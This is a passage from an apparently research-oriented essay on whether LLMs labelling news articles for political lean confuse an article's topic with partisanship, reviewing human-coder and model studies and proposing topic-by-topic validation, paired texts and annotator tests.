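| Elections | Neither | 0.23* | 0.20* | 0.15* | 0.48* |

The results for race fit the idea that models score by topic well, because all four models had their most leftward balance of errors on race. The results for other topics fit poorly. Gemini's errors on immigration went left, and GPT's errors went right slightly more on LGBT issues than on immigration.

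The way the researchers counted errors makes the results hard to interpret. They counted an error as leftward if a model called a right-leaning article left or center, and as rightward if it called a left-leaning or center article right. As described, this count leaves out center articles that a model called left, the error that a plain report on racial justice would produce. It also leaves out left-leaning articles that a model called center, so a model that called everything center would appear to make only leftward errors. Gemini chose center more often than the other models, which may explain much of its −0.61 on race.

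Larger tests suggest that many models choose center too often. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, each given a few labelled examples, on 12,000 AllSides articles split equally between left, center and right. All the commercial models labelled too many articles center, and most of the open ones did so to a lesser extent. The most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an F1 of 0.462, compared with about 0.33 for random guessing. GPT-5 scored 0.448.

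This is evidence against the idea that models constantly find partisanship where there is none. But if AllSides's labels partly reflect the outlet, some of the apparent errors may be neutral reports from partisan outlets that the models labeled correctly. Kennedy and colleagues treat the labels as a practical reference rather than the definitive truth.

A scale with three labels can also hide small errors. The Media Bias Detector's model could rate a plain report −1 on a scale from −5 to 5 but might call it center if it had only three options. A model that tends to choose center on the short scale may therefore still shift its ratings slightly by topic on the longer one.

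### What happens with neutral texts?

Models vary widely in how well they label neutral texts. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested models on headlines and Facebook posts about the war between Israel and Hamas. Three people had labelled these texts as unbiased, biased against Israel, biased against Palestine or one of four other categories. RoBERTa, an older, small language model, labelled a third of the neutral texts as biased even when given definitions of the labels. It also labelled as "unbiased" more than half of the texts that people had labelled as biased against Palestine. GPT-5 matched the human labels 55% of the time, more often than RoBERTa, and tended to label difficult texts "unbiased".

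Some of the errors resemble scoring by topic. The researchers' fine-tuned RoBERTa model labelled the sentence "There are terrorists in my house" as biased against Palestine, although it mentions neither side. The model had apparently learned to associate the word "terrorists" with that bias. It also labelled headlines as biased when they only reported what Benjamin Netanyahu had said. But these labels concern the sides in a war rather than American parties, and RoBERTa's errors are a poor guide to those of current models.

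Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media*, studied about 22,000 articles on the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the years before them. They had no human labels, so their study can show that models disagreed but not which model was wrong. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), the average label for the *Guardian*'s articles on Israel and Hamas was −0.57 from DeepSeek, −0.28 from Gemini and 0.12 from a small classifier based on the older model BERT.

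Scores differed by topic within each outlet, but the models did not always agree on the direction. DeepSeek placed the BBC's articles on Israel and Hamas further left than its articles on Russia and Ukraine (−0.31 against −0.14), while the BERT classifier placed them further right (0.35 against 0.21). The *Guardian*'s scores followed the same pattern. The BBC may have covered the two conflicts differently, but that can't explain both results unless the models applied the labels differently. This is quite possible, since the prompt for DeepSeek and Gemini deliberately left the labels undefined.

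A few individual labels look odd. For example, DeepSeek and the BERT classifier labelled a *Guardian* photography piece left, and Gemini labelled it center. The piece's title begins "A Russian Sami smokes some fish". It may contain political remarks that the title doesn't suggest, but DeepSeek and the classifier may also have labelled it left because they associate indigenous peoples with the left.

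Models do better when they can compare versions of the same story. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025) describes a test with about 167 sets of three articles. Each set had a socialist, a capitalist and a neutral article under the same headline. Models and people agreed moderately well on which was neutral, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.5. This shows that models can recognise differences in treatment when the topic stays the same. The test can't reveal an error that depends on the topic, because such an error would affect all three articles equally.

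The opposite test would change the subject and keep the wording. Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on single sentences in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*. They trained one small classifier on sentences that three LLMs had labelled for biased wording, and another on sentences that humans had labelled. They tested both on neutral sentences and on sentences with small changes.

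| Test | Trained on human labels | Trained on LLM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence: called unbiased | 95.1% | 96.4% |
| Different place name: label unchanged | 98.4% | 97.1% |
| Pronoun in place of a name: label unchanged | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Different minority group: label unchanged | 89.5% | 85.2% |
| Loaded words added: label changes to biased | 41.3% | 66.4% |

The classifier trained on LLM labels did slightly better than the one trained on human labels on neutral sentences, and much better at detecting loaded words. But its label was more likely to change when only the place, person or group in a sentence changed. Replacing one minority group with another changed its label in about 15% of cases, compared with about 10% for the other classifier. The replacement should not have affected the label, so both classifiers sometimes relied on whom a sentence was about.

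The human-labelled training set was much smaller and came from a different collection of sentences, so the LLMs' labels may not be the only cause of the gap. The labels also mark loaded wording, not left or right lean. Horych and colleagues nevertheless show that the method is practical. Someone could apply it to political lean by asking models and human raters to label the plain police and water reports.

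## Do human coders make the same inference?

Human coders also use what they know about parties to interpret political texts, particularly ambiguous ones. Researchers usually judge a model by how well it agrees with people, but people may make the same errors if they, like the model, associate racial justice with Democrats. The two closest experiments, however, test the reverse inference, from a party's name to its position on an issue.

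### Ten coders and 200 statements

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave ten coders 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They removed the original party names and gender-sensitive language, which could also have hinted at the party. They then randomly gave each statement one of four party names or none. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could begin with "We Greens" instead of "We". Coders judged whether each statement took a positive or negative stance on immigration and multiculturalism, or was neutral or unclear.

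The party name a coder saw was random, so any consistent difference in the labels had to come from the name. Coders rated statements more positively under the Greens' name and more negatively under the far-right Freedom Party's. The names of the centre-left Social Democrats and the centre-right People's Party made no difference. (The article's abstract seems to give the wrong direction for the Freedom Party, since a later reanalysis of the data shows more negative labels.) The results suggest that coders relied on party names when a statement was ambiguous.

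Coders are sometimes right to use the party's name. "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" probably means something different from the Greens than from the Freedom Party. Coders should consider who is speaking if their task is to judge what the party meant, but not if it is to label only what the sentence states.

### The same statements, labelled by models

In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so current models may behave differently. The models got the same German statements and instructions as the human coders. Each prompt started a new session, so a model's earlier answers could not influence how it labelled the five versions of a statement. They ran the whole set ten times and used each model's most frequent label.

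The table shows the effect of each party name on the labels, relative to no name. The numbers come from an ordered logistic regression, which places statements on a continuous scale from negative to positive and estimates the cutoffs between labels. Positive numbers mean the name moved labels towards "positive", and asterisks mark significant effects.

| Party name added | Human coders | Models |
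|---|---|---|
| Greens | 1.06* | 2.19* |
| Social Democrats | 0.00 | 1.03* |
| People's Party | −0.09 | −0.37* |
| Freedom Party | −0.80* | −2.77* |

These numbers are easier to interpret as probabilities. For a statement with average content, the models' results imply:

probability of a positive label = 1 / (1 + e^(1.78 − effect of the name))

The probability is about 14% without a party name (effect 0) and about 60% with the Greens' name (effect 2.19), an increase of 46 percentage points. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), an earlier version of the study, compares this with an increase of 22 points for human coders.

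The published version omits that comparison and gives a smaller figure for the models, 13.9 points. This is an average over all 200 statements, including clear ones whose labels a party name is unlikely to affect. It amounts to about 28 more positive labels.

The models' labels probably depended more on party names than the human coders' labels did, but "twice as much" is too precise. This kind of regression tends to give larger numbers for more consistent coders, and a model's most frequent answer out of ten is likely to be more consistent than the answers of ten different people.

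The models also reacted to the centrist parties' names. Adding the Social Democrats' name made a positive label 6.7 points more likely on average. With that name added, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative. Human coders changed about as many neutral labels to negative as to positive, so their changes cancelled out. The People's Party's name had a weaker effect, which was significant only when the regression accounted for differences between statements.

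Agreement between models and people was moderate, with Krippendorff's alpha averaging 0.56 for Llama 3.1, 0.55 for GPT-4o and 0.43 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4o's alpha was 0.68 on statements with the Social Democrats' name and only 0.37 on those with the Freedom Party's. A researcher who checked GPT-4o mostly on centre-left texts would have overestimated how well it agreed with people on far-right ones. Repeating the task wouldn't have revealed this difference, because the models' labels were fairly stable from run to run, especially Llama's.

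Human coders sometimes relied more on background knowledge than the models did. One statement without a party name proposed an annual assessment of how many immigrants Austria needed and with what qualifications. The models labelled it neutral, but the human coders labelled it negative. Vallejo Vera and Driggers suggest that the coders recognised a theme of Austrian anti-immigration politics. If so, they made an inference from the topic that the models did not.

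### Telling the models to ignore the party

Vallejo Vera and Driggers also told the models to ignore the party named in the prompt, but the party names still affected the labels in the same directions and to a similar degree. For the Greens and Social Democrats, the shift towards positive labels was slightly larger than with the original prompt. Asking the models to answer as an average citizen or as one with little information didn't remove the effect either.

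This result, like Mistral 7B's failure to apply the rule that excluded education, suggests that a sentence in the codebook may not be enough to stop a model from treating topic as political lean. But the instruction was short, and the researchers didn't test a codebook with worked examples of how to label a statement without using the name.

The effect seems to depend on whether a party has a well-known position. Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the test with 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, most of them on less divisive issues. They found no systematic differences between party names. GPT-3.5 labelled more statements negative with any party name than without one, and GPT-4o labelled fewer.

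Other information about a text's author, such as nationality, also biased models' judgements of the text in research by Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale, which the University of Zurich reported in November 2025.

### From party to issue, and from issue to party

In both Austrian experiments, coders knew the party and had to infer its position on an issue. A model that scores a plain report on border crossings as Republican makes the reverse inference, from issue to party. Both inferences can draw on the same association in a model's training text, but one can be reliable when the other is not.

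Suppose the Greens publish 20 statements on immigration, 18 of them welcoming, while the other parties publish 80, 32 of them welcoming. Someone who sees that a statement is from the Greens and guesses that it is welcoming would be right 90% of the time. But only 18 of the 50 welcoming statements come from the Greens, so someone who sees a welcoming statement and guesses "Greens" would be right 36% of the time. Someone who guesses "Greens" knowing only that the statement is about immigration would be right 20% of the time.

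The experiments therefore show that people and models have both learned associations between parties and issues and use them when labelling ambiguous texts, not that they infer a party from a topic.

Some evidence suggests that people infer a person's party from issues. *Groups, Behaviors, and Issues as Cues of Partisan Attachments in the Public* describes an experiment in which people read invented biographies with randomly chosen details and guessed each person's party. They relied more on the person's positions on issues than on group identities or social behaviour. But in the participants' own biographies, issues mattered far less to party loyalty, and group identities predicted it better. People seem to overestimate how much someone's views on issues reveal about their party.

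Those biographies included positions, though, and a plain news report has none. Voters also largely agree on which party goes with which issue priority, even if they know little about politics. A priority is closer to a topic than a position is, but it is still a person's choice, and a reporter who covers the border because an editor asked for the story hasn't made that choice.

### Reading a position into a plain sentence

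People sometimes find a position in a sentence that doesn't state one. For *Whose truth is it anyway?*, van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States. Some participants read sentences with a clear position, such as a statement by Republicans that immigration should be more difficult. Others read vaguer sentences, such as "Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders". For some participants, chosen at random, the researchers replaced the party's name with an X. They then asked whether the party was in favour, was against or had taken no stance.

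In an exploratory analysis, 85% of participants who saw the party's name read a stance into the vague sentences. With the name hidden, 80% still did, so most of these inferences didn't depend on knowing the party.

Many of those people's answers were reasonable, however. A party that wants the tax system "implemented differently" is presumably unhappy with the current one, even if it doesn't say what it would change. The participants were also members of the public rather than trained coders, and they were asked about a party's position on an issue, not whether the sentence supported a party.

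The sentence about immigrants crossing the border is the closest to a plain news report, because it makes a factual claim and doesn't call for change. When the party's name was hidden, this was the only vague sentence that participants did not generally interpret as a stance. This suggests that people can recognise a plain statement on a charged topic. But another analysis in the same article found that hiding the party made people more likely to read a stance into immigration sentences, and the researchers don't explain how the two results fit together.

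### Readers' own politics

A coder's political views can cause a different kind of error. In the "hostile media effect", people on opposing sides tend to see the same coverage as slanted against them. A Democrat might label a neutral report on border crossings as Republican, while a Republican might label it as Democratic.

Recruiting coders from both parties can partly correct for their partisan bias, since their errors would point in opposite directions, but it doesn't correct for topic association. Democrats and Republicans both know that Republicans talk about the border more, so both could score a report about the border too far right, and averaging their scores would not remove the error.

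It is unclear how much coders' politics affects their labels in practice. Vallejo Vera and Driggers cite a meta-analysis in which coders' partisanship and gender influenced both subjective and objective coding tasks. The results often failed to generalise, and a gender bias among American coders didn't appear among Dutch ones. Van der Velden and colleagues found that, overall, ideological distance from a party had almost no effect on whether participants identified its stance correctly. Distance mattered slightly more for vague sentences, but in opposite directions in the two countries studied.

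Neither result rules out the hostile media effect. Van der Velden and colleagues asked what a party thought, which gave participants less reason to feel the text was unfair to them. A better test would have committed supporters of both parties judge the slant of the same full articles.

### When people see the model's answer

Human agreement with a model is even harder to interpret when people have seen the model's answer. *The explanation makes sense* recruited 124 American crowd workers in August 2024. Each worker read headlines and short excerpts from three articles on the same story, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, without seeing the outlets' names. The workers labelled each excerpt left, center or right and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw GPT-4o's label with an explanation, which was one sentence for half of the workers and three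 bullet points for the rest. Finally, they labelled the excerpt again and wrote why they agreed or disagreed with the model.

Of the 372 comments, half (186) expressed no opinion about the model's answer, 131 agreed with it, 32 disagreed and 23 were mixed. The small number of disagreements makes the workers look more compliant than they were, since their final labels differed from GPT-4o's in 28% of cases.

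The workers' labels matched GPT-4o's 61% of the time before they saw its answer and 72% afterwards. Workers who had initially disagreed switched to the model's label in 32 of 76 cases after a detailed explanation, but in only 10 of 68 after a brief one. No group simply read the excerpts twice, so some workers might have changed their labels anyway. The model's label differed between the detailed and brief versions for 8 of the 60 articles, but workers still switched more often after detailed explanations when the researchers excluded those articles.

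Agreement rose after the workers saw GPT-4o's answer, but their labels matched the outlets' AllSides ratings 47% of the time both before and after. When GPT-4o's label matched the outlet's rating, the workers' match rate rose from 68% to 76%, and when it didn't, their match rate fell from 26% to 18%. Their average confidence rose from 5.3 to 5.8, by about the same amount in both cases. An outlet's rating can be wrong for a particular excerpt, so some of the label changes behind the fall to 18% may have been improvements.

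The workers also agreed more with one another after seeing the model's answers, with their average alpha rising from 0.18 to 0.28. Researchers often treat agreement between coders as a sign of quality, but at least part of this increase probably came from reading the same explanation. Showing raters a model's label before asking for theirs risks inflating agreement in the same way.

In their comments, some workers rejected the model's label because they thought it reflected the article's topic rather than how the article treated it. One complained that the model was "focusing on the policy being discussed, not how it is being discussed". Another accepted that an article covered a Biden policy in line with left-wing values but said the article was just reporting facts.

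Other workers accepted the association between patriotism and right-leaning politics. Workers who agreed with GPT-4o's right-leaning labels sometimes cited patriotic themes, as GPT-4o had when it scored the Olympian's story as Republican. They had already read the model's explanations, so they may have been repeating them. But they were free to reject patriotism as evidence of political lean, and they evidently found it reasonable.

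### What human agreement can certify

Suppose a model and a panel of people independently label the plain report on the police board as slightly Democratic. Their agreement suggests that the label isn't a quirk of the model and that other readers would see the report similarly. It doesn't show that the report supports Democrats, because the model and the people could have relied on the same association between the topic and the party. A larger panel would measure the shared reading more precisely without making it more correct. Disagreement doesn't prove that the model is wrong either, since the panel may be counting a topic that the codebook excludes.

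An overall agreement rate also depends on how many easy texts the sample contains. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with individual human annotators on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The best predictor of whether a model matched an annotator was how much the annotators disagreed with one another about the text. Their gender, race and education were much weaker predictors, and the study did not test their politics. By the same logic, a model could have a high overall agreement rate and still mislabel most plain reports on charged topics, if the sample contained few such reports and many obviously partisan articles.

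Whether a shared association counts as an error also depends on the research question. Van der Velden and colleagues distinguish studies of a text's author from studies of its audience. A study of how Americans perceive reports on police oversight should include the associations that readers bring to them, and the right standard is a representative sample of readers. To find out whether a newspaper favours a party, researchers need a fixed definition of political lean and coders trained to apply it, even when their first impression of an article differs.

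## How should the labels be checked against human raters?

To find out whether a model mistakes an article's topic for its political lean, researchers need human labels for enough articles on each topic, from raters who haven't seen the model's answers. They also need to record whether the model's scores fall to the left or the right of the raters' scores. The Media Bias Detector team has checked GPT-4o's lean scores against human judgement twice. The second check was much better than the first, but neither could have revealed this error.

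### Raters who had seen the answer

For the preprint, Haider and colleagues had three doctoral students in communication review 50 articles from August to October 2024. Each student read an article and GPT-4o's paragraph about its lean, and rated how much they agreed with the paragraph. They then saw the model's score and either accepted it or entered a different one. On average, the students agreed with the paragraph for 73.3% of articles, somewhat agreed for 12.7%, and disagreed at least somewhat for 10.7%.

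These figures are weak evidence of how the students would have scored the articles themselves. Many people associate patriotism with Republicans, so a paragraph that makes this link is easy to accept, and a student who accepts it has little reason to change a +3 to a 0. Psychologists call this pull towards the first answer a person sees "anchoring". Haider and colleagues knew about the risk, but argued that visitors to the website also see the label first and then decide whether it makes sense, and that more than one score can be reasonable for the same article. That justifies the exercise as a test of whether the labels look plausible, but they conceded that independent coding would have been more rigorous.

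Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how strongly suggested labels can influence human raters. They had 410 crowd workers label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy or the cost of housing. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. The workers adopted so many of the suggestions that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. When the researchers used these labels to grade the models, the models' measured performance rose. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident but were no faster. They seem to have kept paying attention, since they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as those who worked alone.

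The doctoral students who checked the Detector's labels follow US politics and may be harder to sway than crowd workers, but their codebook gave them another reason to agree with GPT-4o. It contained five sample articles with scores, so that they could "calibrate" themselves to the model's reasoning and numbers. One was the article about the power company and its coal plant, whose score rested partly on its topic. A student who learned from this example would count topic towards lean, so later agreement with GPT-4o about a similar article would show only that both had followed the same rule.

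Even so, raters can object to a label they have seen, like the student who complained about the scores of non-political articles. *The LLM Effect* (2024), which also covers annotators who worked with a model's labels, reports concerns that the model reacted too strongly to specific words. Comments like these are useful for discovering a type of error, but they can't show how common it is.

### Raters who worked independently

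For the version in *Science Advances*, three doctoral students scored 50 articles themselves, which removed the anchoring problem. Haider and colleagues found that the students' lean scores correlated with one another at 0.756 on average, and that GPT-4o's scores correlated with the students' at 0.800. The agreement between students also provided a standard for judging the model, because a correlation of 0.80 looks better when two trained people reach only 0.76.

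The team concluded that the model's agreement with people was statistically indistinguishable from people's agreement with one another, because the confidence intervals overlapped. But the test used only 50 articles and the intervals were wide (0.60 to 0.88 for the students and 0.68 to 0.89 for the model), so it could easily have missed a real difference.

A bigger limitation is how the team chose the articles. It divided GPT-4o's lean and tone scores into five ranges each and drew two articles from each of the 25 combinations. This guarantees a mix of lean and tone, but it ignores topic. The Detector uses 33 topics, so the 50 articles would average one or two per topic, and the sample may have included no plain reports on racial justice or border crossings.

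Choosing articles by the model's scores also makes it harder to measure the direction of its errors. If GPT-4o gives an article −5, a human rater can only agree or choose a score further right. Even a model with random errors would therefore seem to exaggerate at both ends of the scale. Researchers can avoid this by drawing articles at random within each topic.

The *Science Advances* article also checks each outlet's average lean against two older sets of ratings, one of them from the crowdsourced study by Budak, Goel and Rao. The match was very close, with R² values (the share of variation that one set explains in the other) of 0.95 and 0.98. But scoring articles by topic could improve this match. Breitbart covered immigration policy much more than CNN or the *Guardian* did. If GPT-4o scored plain immigration reports too far right, Breitbart's average would move further right, where the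 older ratings already place it.

### How a high correlation can hide the error

Suppose human raters score 50 articles, with an average score of 0 and a variance of 10. That variance is realistic for such a test, since GPT-4o's scores had a variance of about 11 when the Detector's team drew articles evenly from across the scale. Now suppose a model gives the same scores as the humans except on five plain reports on racial justice, which the humans scored 0 and the model scores −3.

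The five shifts add 0.1 × 0.9 × 3² = 0.81 to the variance of the model's scores. They don't change the covariance between the two sets of scores, because the five articles are at the human average. The correlation is therefore:

r = 10 / √(10 × 10.81) ≈ 0.96

A correlation of 0.96 would impress most reviewers, even though the model is off by three points on all five plain reports on racial justice in the sample. In practice, other disagreements between the model and the raters would make the error even harder to detect. If the correlation were 0.80 without these five errors, they would reduce it to 0.78, a change far too small to notice with 50 articles.

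Errors in opposite directions are also easy to miss. If the model also scored five plain border reports +3 instead of 0, the correlation would still be 0.92 and the average difference from the human scores would be exactly 0. A constant shift doesn't affect correlation, so if the model scored every article three points too far left, the correlation would be 1.

Accuracy has a similar weakness. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling, 2025) tested combinations of four models and five prompts on 2,459 YouTube comments that people had already coded. When asked whether a comment was rational, most combinations matched the human label 84% or 85% of the time. But their estimates of how many comments were rational varied widely, and all but four differed significantly from the human figure. The researchers reported rationality because it illustrated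 their findings most clearly, so the problem may be smaller for other concepts.

They also compared the models' errors with simulated random errors. All the combinations agreed with the human coders on about 20% of the comments, which were presumably easy. On the rest, the models agreed with one another more than with the coders. A second model may repeat the first one's mistakes, so it is a poor substitute for human raters.

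Haider and colleagues argue that individual misclassifications matter less when researchers average across hundreds or thousands of articles. That is true of random errors, but neither of their validations tested whether the errors were random. Their repeat test couldn't show this either, because a systematic error would recur on every run.

### A checking procedure

A better check measures the error separately for each topic:

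1. Fix the definition of lean. The codebook should say whether topic alone can make an article lean, and include plain reports on charged topics as examples. The model and the raters should use the same codebook.
2. Sample by topic. Researchers should include topics that people associate with each party, as well as a control topic such as water bills. Within each topic, they should draw articles at random from those that name no party or politician. Someone should also confirm the topic labels, since annotators who reviewed the Detector's in June 2025 found 86.5% of them correct.
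3. Recruit at least three raters with mixed politics, so that their own partisan biases don't all point the same way. They should work independently, without seeing the outlet's name or the model's score and reasons. Mixing the topics also keeps them from reading 30 border reports in a row.
4. Ask about issue stance and party support separately. Does the article favour one side of an issue? Does it treat either party well or badly? The raters can give an overall lean score after answering these questions.
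5. Subtract the raters' average score from the model's for each article, keeping the sign. Then report the average difference for each topic with a confidence interval.

The separate questions matter because raters may share the model's association, in which case the difference would be close to 0. If they also say that a plain border report takes no position and treats neither party well or badly, then its correct score is 0 under a codebook that counts only viewpoints and party support, whatever the raters' overall impression was. For such articles, the model's average score directly measures its error. This depends on raters answering the two questions carefully, and some people will find a stance in almost anything.

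The separate answers also identify articles that support a cause but no party. A partisan score for one of these articles may be correct, depending on the codebook, so researchers shouldn't automatically count it as an error.

The results for an imaginary model, with 32 articles on each topic, might look like this. Negative numbers are further towards the Democrats.

| Topic | Raters' average | Model's average | Difference | 95% interval |
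|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial justice | −0.1 | −1.4 | −1.3 | −2.0 to −0.6 |
| Border crossings | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.9 |
| Water bills | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.6 to 0.8 |

The two clear errors cancel out, so the average difference across the three topics is 0. The result for water bills gives no sign of a general tilt towards either party.

### How many articles does each topic need?

The number depends on the smallest shift that researchers want to detect and on how much the differences between model and raters vary from article to article:

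articles per topic = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the differences)² / (shift)²

The 1.96 is for a 95% confidence level, and the 0.84 is for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. If the differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a one-point shift takes 7.84 × 4 / 1, or about 32 articles. An exact calculation for small samples gives 34. The confidence interval would then extend about 0.7 points on either side of the average.

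A standard deviation of 2 is a reasonable guess. If the students' scores in the second validation were as spread out as GPT-4o's, a correlation of 0.80 implies that the differences between the model and a single student had a standard deviation of about 2.1. Averaging three raters would reduce this. Plain reports should also vary less than a sample that includes strongly partisan articles, so 32 is probably more than needed.

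Smaller shifts take many more articles to detect, about 126 per topic for a shift of half a point. With two articles on a topic, more than the second validation had on average, researchers could expect to detect only a shift of about four points or more.

Covering all 33 of the Detector's topics would take 1,056 articles, or 3,168 readings if three raters read each one. Most researchers would do better to choose the few topics that matter most to their study. Even if the model made no topic errors, 33 tests at the usual 5% level would falsely flag one or two topics on average, so researchers need to correct for the number of tests.

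The Detector's team already has a sample that would be useful for this check. Three annotators coded 512 articles, spread as evenly as possible across the topics, to check the system's topic labels, which come from the smaller model GPT-4o-mini. The sample has about 15 articles per topic, so if raters also scored them for lean, a shift of about 1.4 points would be detectable. Many of the articles presumably name a party, though, so the number of plain reports would be smaller. Researchers can use such human scores to correct a study's estimates as well as to check the model.

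### Paired texts

A topic-by-topic sample can reveal that a model scores border reports too far right, but real border reports may differ from other articles in more than their topic. Paired texts remove this uncertainty. A researcher writes two versions of a report that differ only in topic, and the model scores each one separately. For example:

| Topic | Text |
|---|---|
| Border | Border agents counted 4,200 crossings in May, 6% more than in April, the agency said on Monday. |
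| Bridge traffic | Bridge operators counted 4,200 crossings in May, 6% more than in April, the agency said on Monday. |

If the model consistently scores the first version further right across many such pairs, the topic must be the cause. Ten pairs would be enough to detect a one-point gap if the gaps had a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation is plausibly smaller than before because the two texts in a pair share most of their wording. The pairs should come from ten different reports, since ten versions of the same sentence would mostly show how the model scores that sentence.

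Human raters should still check that both versions treat their subject the same way, because a word's connotations can depend on the topic. For example, "surge" is an ordinary word for electricity demand, but many readers find it loaded when it refers to migrants.

A model that gave every text a 0 would pass this test. Researchers therefore also need pairs that keep the topic but change the treatment, for instance by adding a sentence that calls for tighter border controls. If changing the topic moves the score by 1.5 points and adding the sentence moves it by 2, topic affects the score three quarters as much as open advocacy does.

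Researchers can also alter real articles. To test whether patriotism raised GPT-4o's score for the Fox report on Kerri Walsh Jennings, they could first remove the outlet's name, then describe her as a Canadian who is proud to represent Canada. If the score fell from +3 to 0 only after the second change, American patriotism would be the likely cause. Unlike cutting the patriotic passages, changing the country keeps the article's length and warmth the same.

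Altered and invented texts are often tidier than real news, which mixes topics and quotes people with opinions. The gap in labels between paired texts may therefore not equal the average error in a real collection. A random sample of real articles is better for measuring the size of the error, though pairs are better for establishing its cause.

### A screen for articles that mention no party

Human raters can read a few hundred articles, but the Detector's 2024 collection contains more than 140,000. Software could use GPT-4o's existing sentence labels to search the whole collection for suspicious scores, such as a lean of at least two points in an article where no sentence refers to a party. Haider and colleagues tested these labels on 1,011 sentences from 25 articles and found an average Cohen's kappa of 0.73 between annotators and 0.69 between the model and the annotators. For the tone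 of a sentence, both figures were only about 0.5.

A rule that depends on every sentence in an article can misclassify many articles even when the sentence labels are fairly accurate. The articles in that test averaged about 40 sentences. If the model wrongly marks 2% of sentences as references to a party, and the mistakes are independent, it will mark at least one sentence in 55% of the articles that mention no party, and the screen will miss those articles. Allowing one or two marked sentences would recover many of them but also let in some articles that do name a party. Searching for the names of parties and politicians may work better, because it doesn't depend on whether the model treats border policy as a reference to Republicans.

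A flagged score isn't necessarily wrong. Among the team's ten published examples, the screen would probably flag both the Fox report (+3) and the *Guardian* column on the British riots (−5). Only the column takes a clear stance on an issue, so its score is easier to defend. Raters would need to read the flagged articles and answer the same questions about issue stance and party support. The most useful result would be the number of flagged articles in which they find neither a stance nor party support, broken down by topic and score direction.

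The screen misses one-point errors and articles that mention a party in passing but still get their score from the topic, so this number wouldn't be an error rate for the whole collection. The screen is an easy way to find examples, and it could help researchers decide which topics to sample properly.

### The alternative annotator test

None of these checks settles whether a model is good enough to replace a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It requires at least three people to label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

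The test leaves out one person at a time. For each article, it compares the model's score and that person's score with the scores of the remaining raters. The researchers calculate the share of articles on which the model is at least as close to the others as the person is, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. Ties count for both. The model beats that person if a significance test supports the following:

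model's share > person's share − ε

The margin ε (epsilon) allows for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. After a correction for multiple tests, the model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

This puts the burden of proof on the model, so a small sample makes the alternative annotator test harder to pass. When the Detector's team looked for overlapping confidence intervals, a small sample helped the model, because it widened the intervals and made an overlap more likely.

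Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. In the dataset most similar to news scoring, which asked yes-or-no questions about how climate articles framed their subject, GPT-4o beat all four annotators. But success could vary within a dataset. Models describing skin lesions in images did well on colour but struggled with shape. The researchers therefore recommend testing each domain separately and correcting for the use of multiple tests. For political lean, each topic should count as a domain.

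The earlier example with 50 articles shows why. Suppose three human raters agree on every score, and the model matches them except on the five plain reports on racial justice. The model ties with each person on 45 articles and loses on five, so its share is 90% and each person's is 100%. With the margin for experts, the model beats all three and passes the test. With the margin for skilled annotators, it would need about 150 articles with the same proportion of errors to pass. If the researchers tested only the plain reports on racial justice, the model would lose every comparison and fail.

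Even a separate test for each topic measures only how often the model is further from the other raters, so a model that scored plain border reports +1 would fail in the same way as one that scored them −4. Researchers still need the signed differences to see which way the model errs and by how much.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) lets different people label different articles, as long as each article has at least three human labels, so the same three people don't have to read several hundred articles. The software draws three of these labels for each article, replaces one with the model's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this many times with resampled articles. The model passes if the results show with enough confidence that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%.

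Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 with the best of several prompts for each combination. So researchers can't assume that even a recent model will pass on a new task.

The researchers recommend their test only when the human raters' alpha is at least 0.2, because below about 0.1 a model that answers at random can pass. This could rule out some checks of political lean. In *The explanation makes sense*, the crowd workers' alpha averaged only 0.18 before they saw GPT-4o's labels.

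Omar and colleagues also propose running the test separately for different groups of raters. A researcher could compare the model with Democrats and then with Republicans, using at least three labels per article from each group. This could expose a model that agrees with only one side, but not an association that both sides share with the model. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that shared bias limits every test that relies on human labels. Paired texts are less vulnerable to shared bias because raters only have to confirm that two texts treat their subjects alike.

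## What does the error do to a study's findings, and can it be corrected?

A model that systematically mistakes topic for political lean can make two news outlets appear to differ in lean when they treat every story the same way but cover different topics. Collecting more articles makes this false difference look more certain. Researchers can correct the error statistically if they have human labels that don't share it.

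### Two neutral outlets

Suppose outlets A and B treat every story neutrally and the codebook excludes topic, so every article should score 0. But the model adds −2 to stories about social justice and +2 to stories about the border.

| | Outlet A | Outlet B |
|---|---|---|
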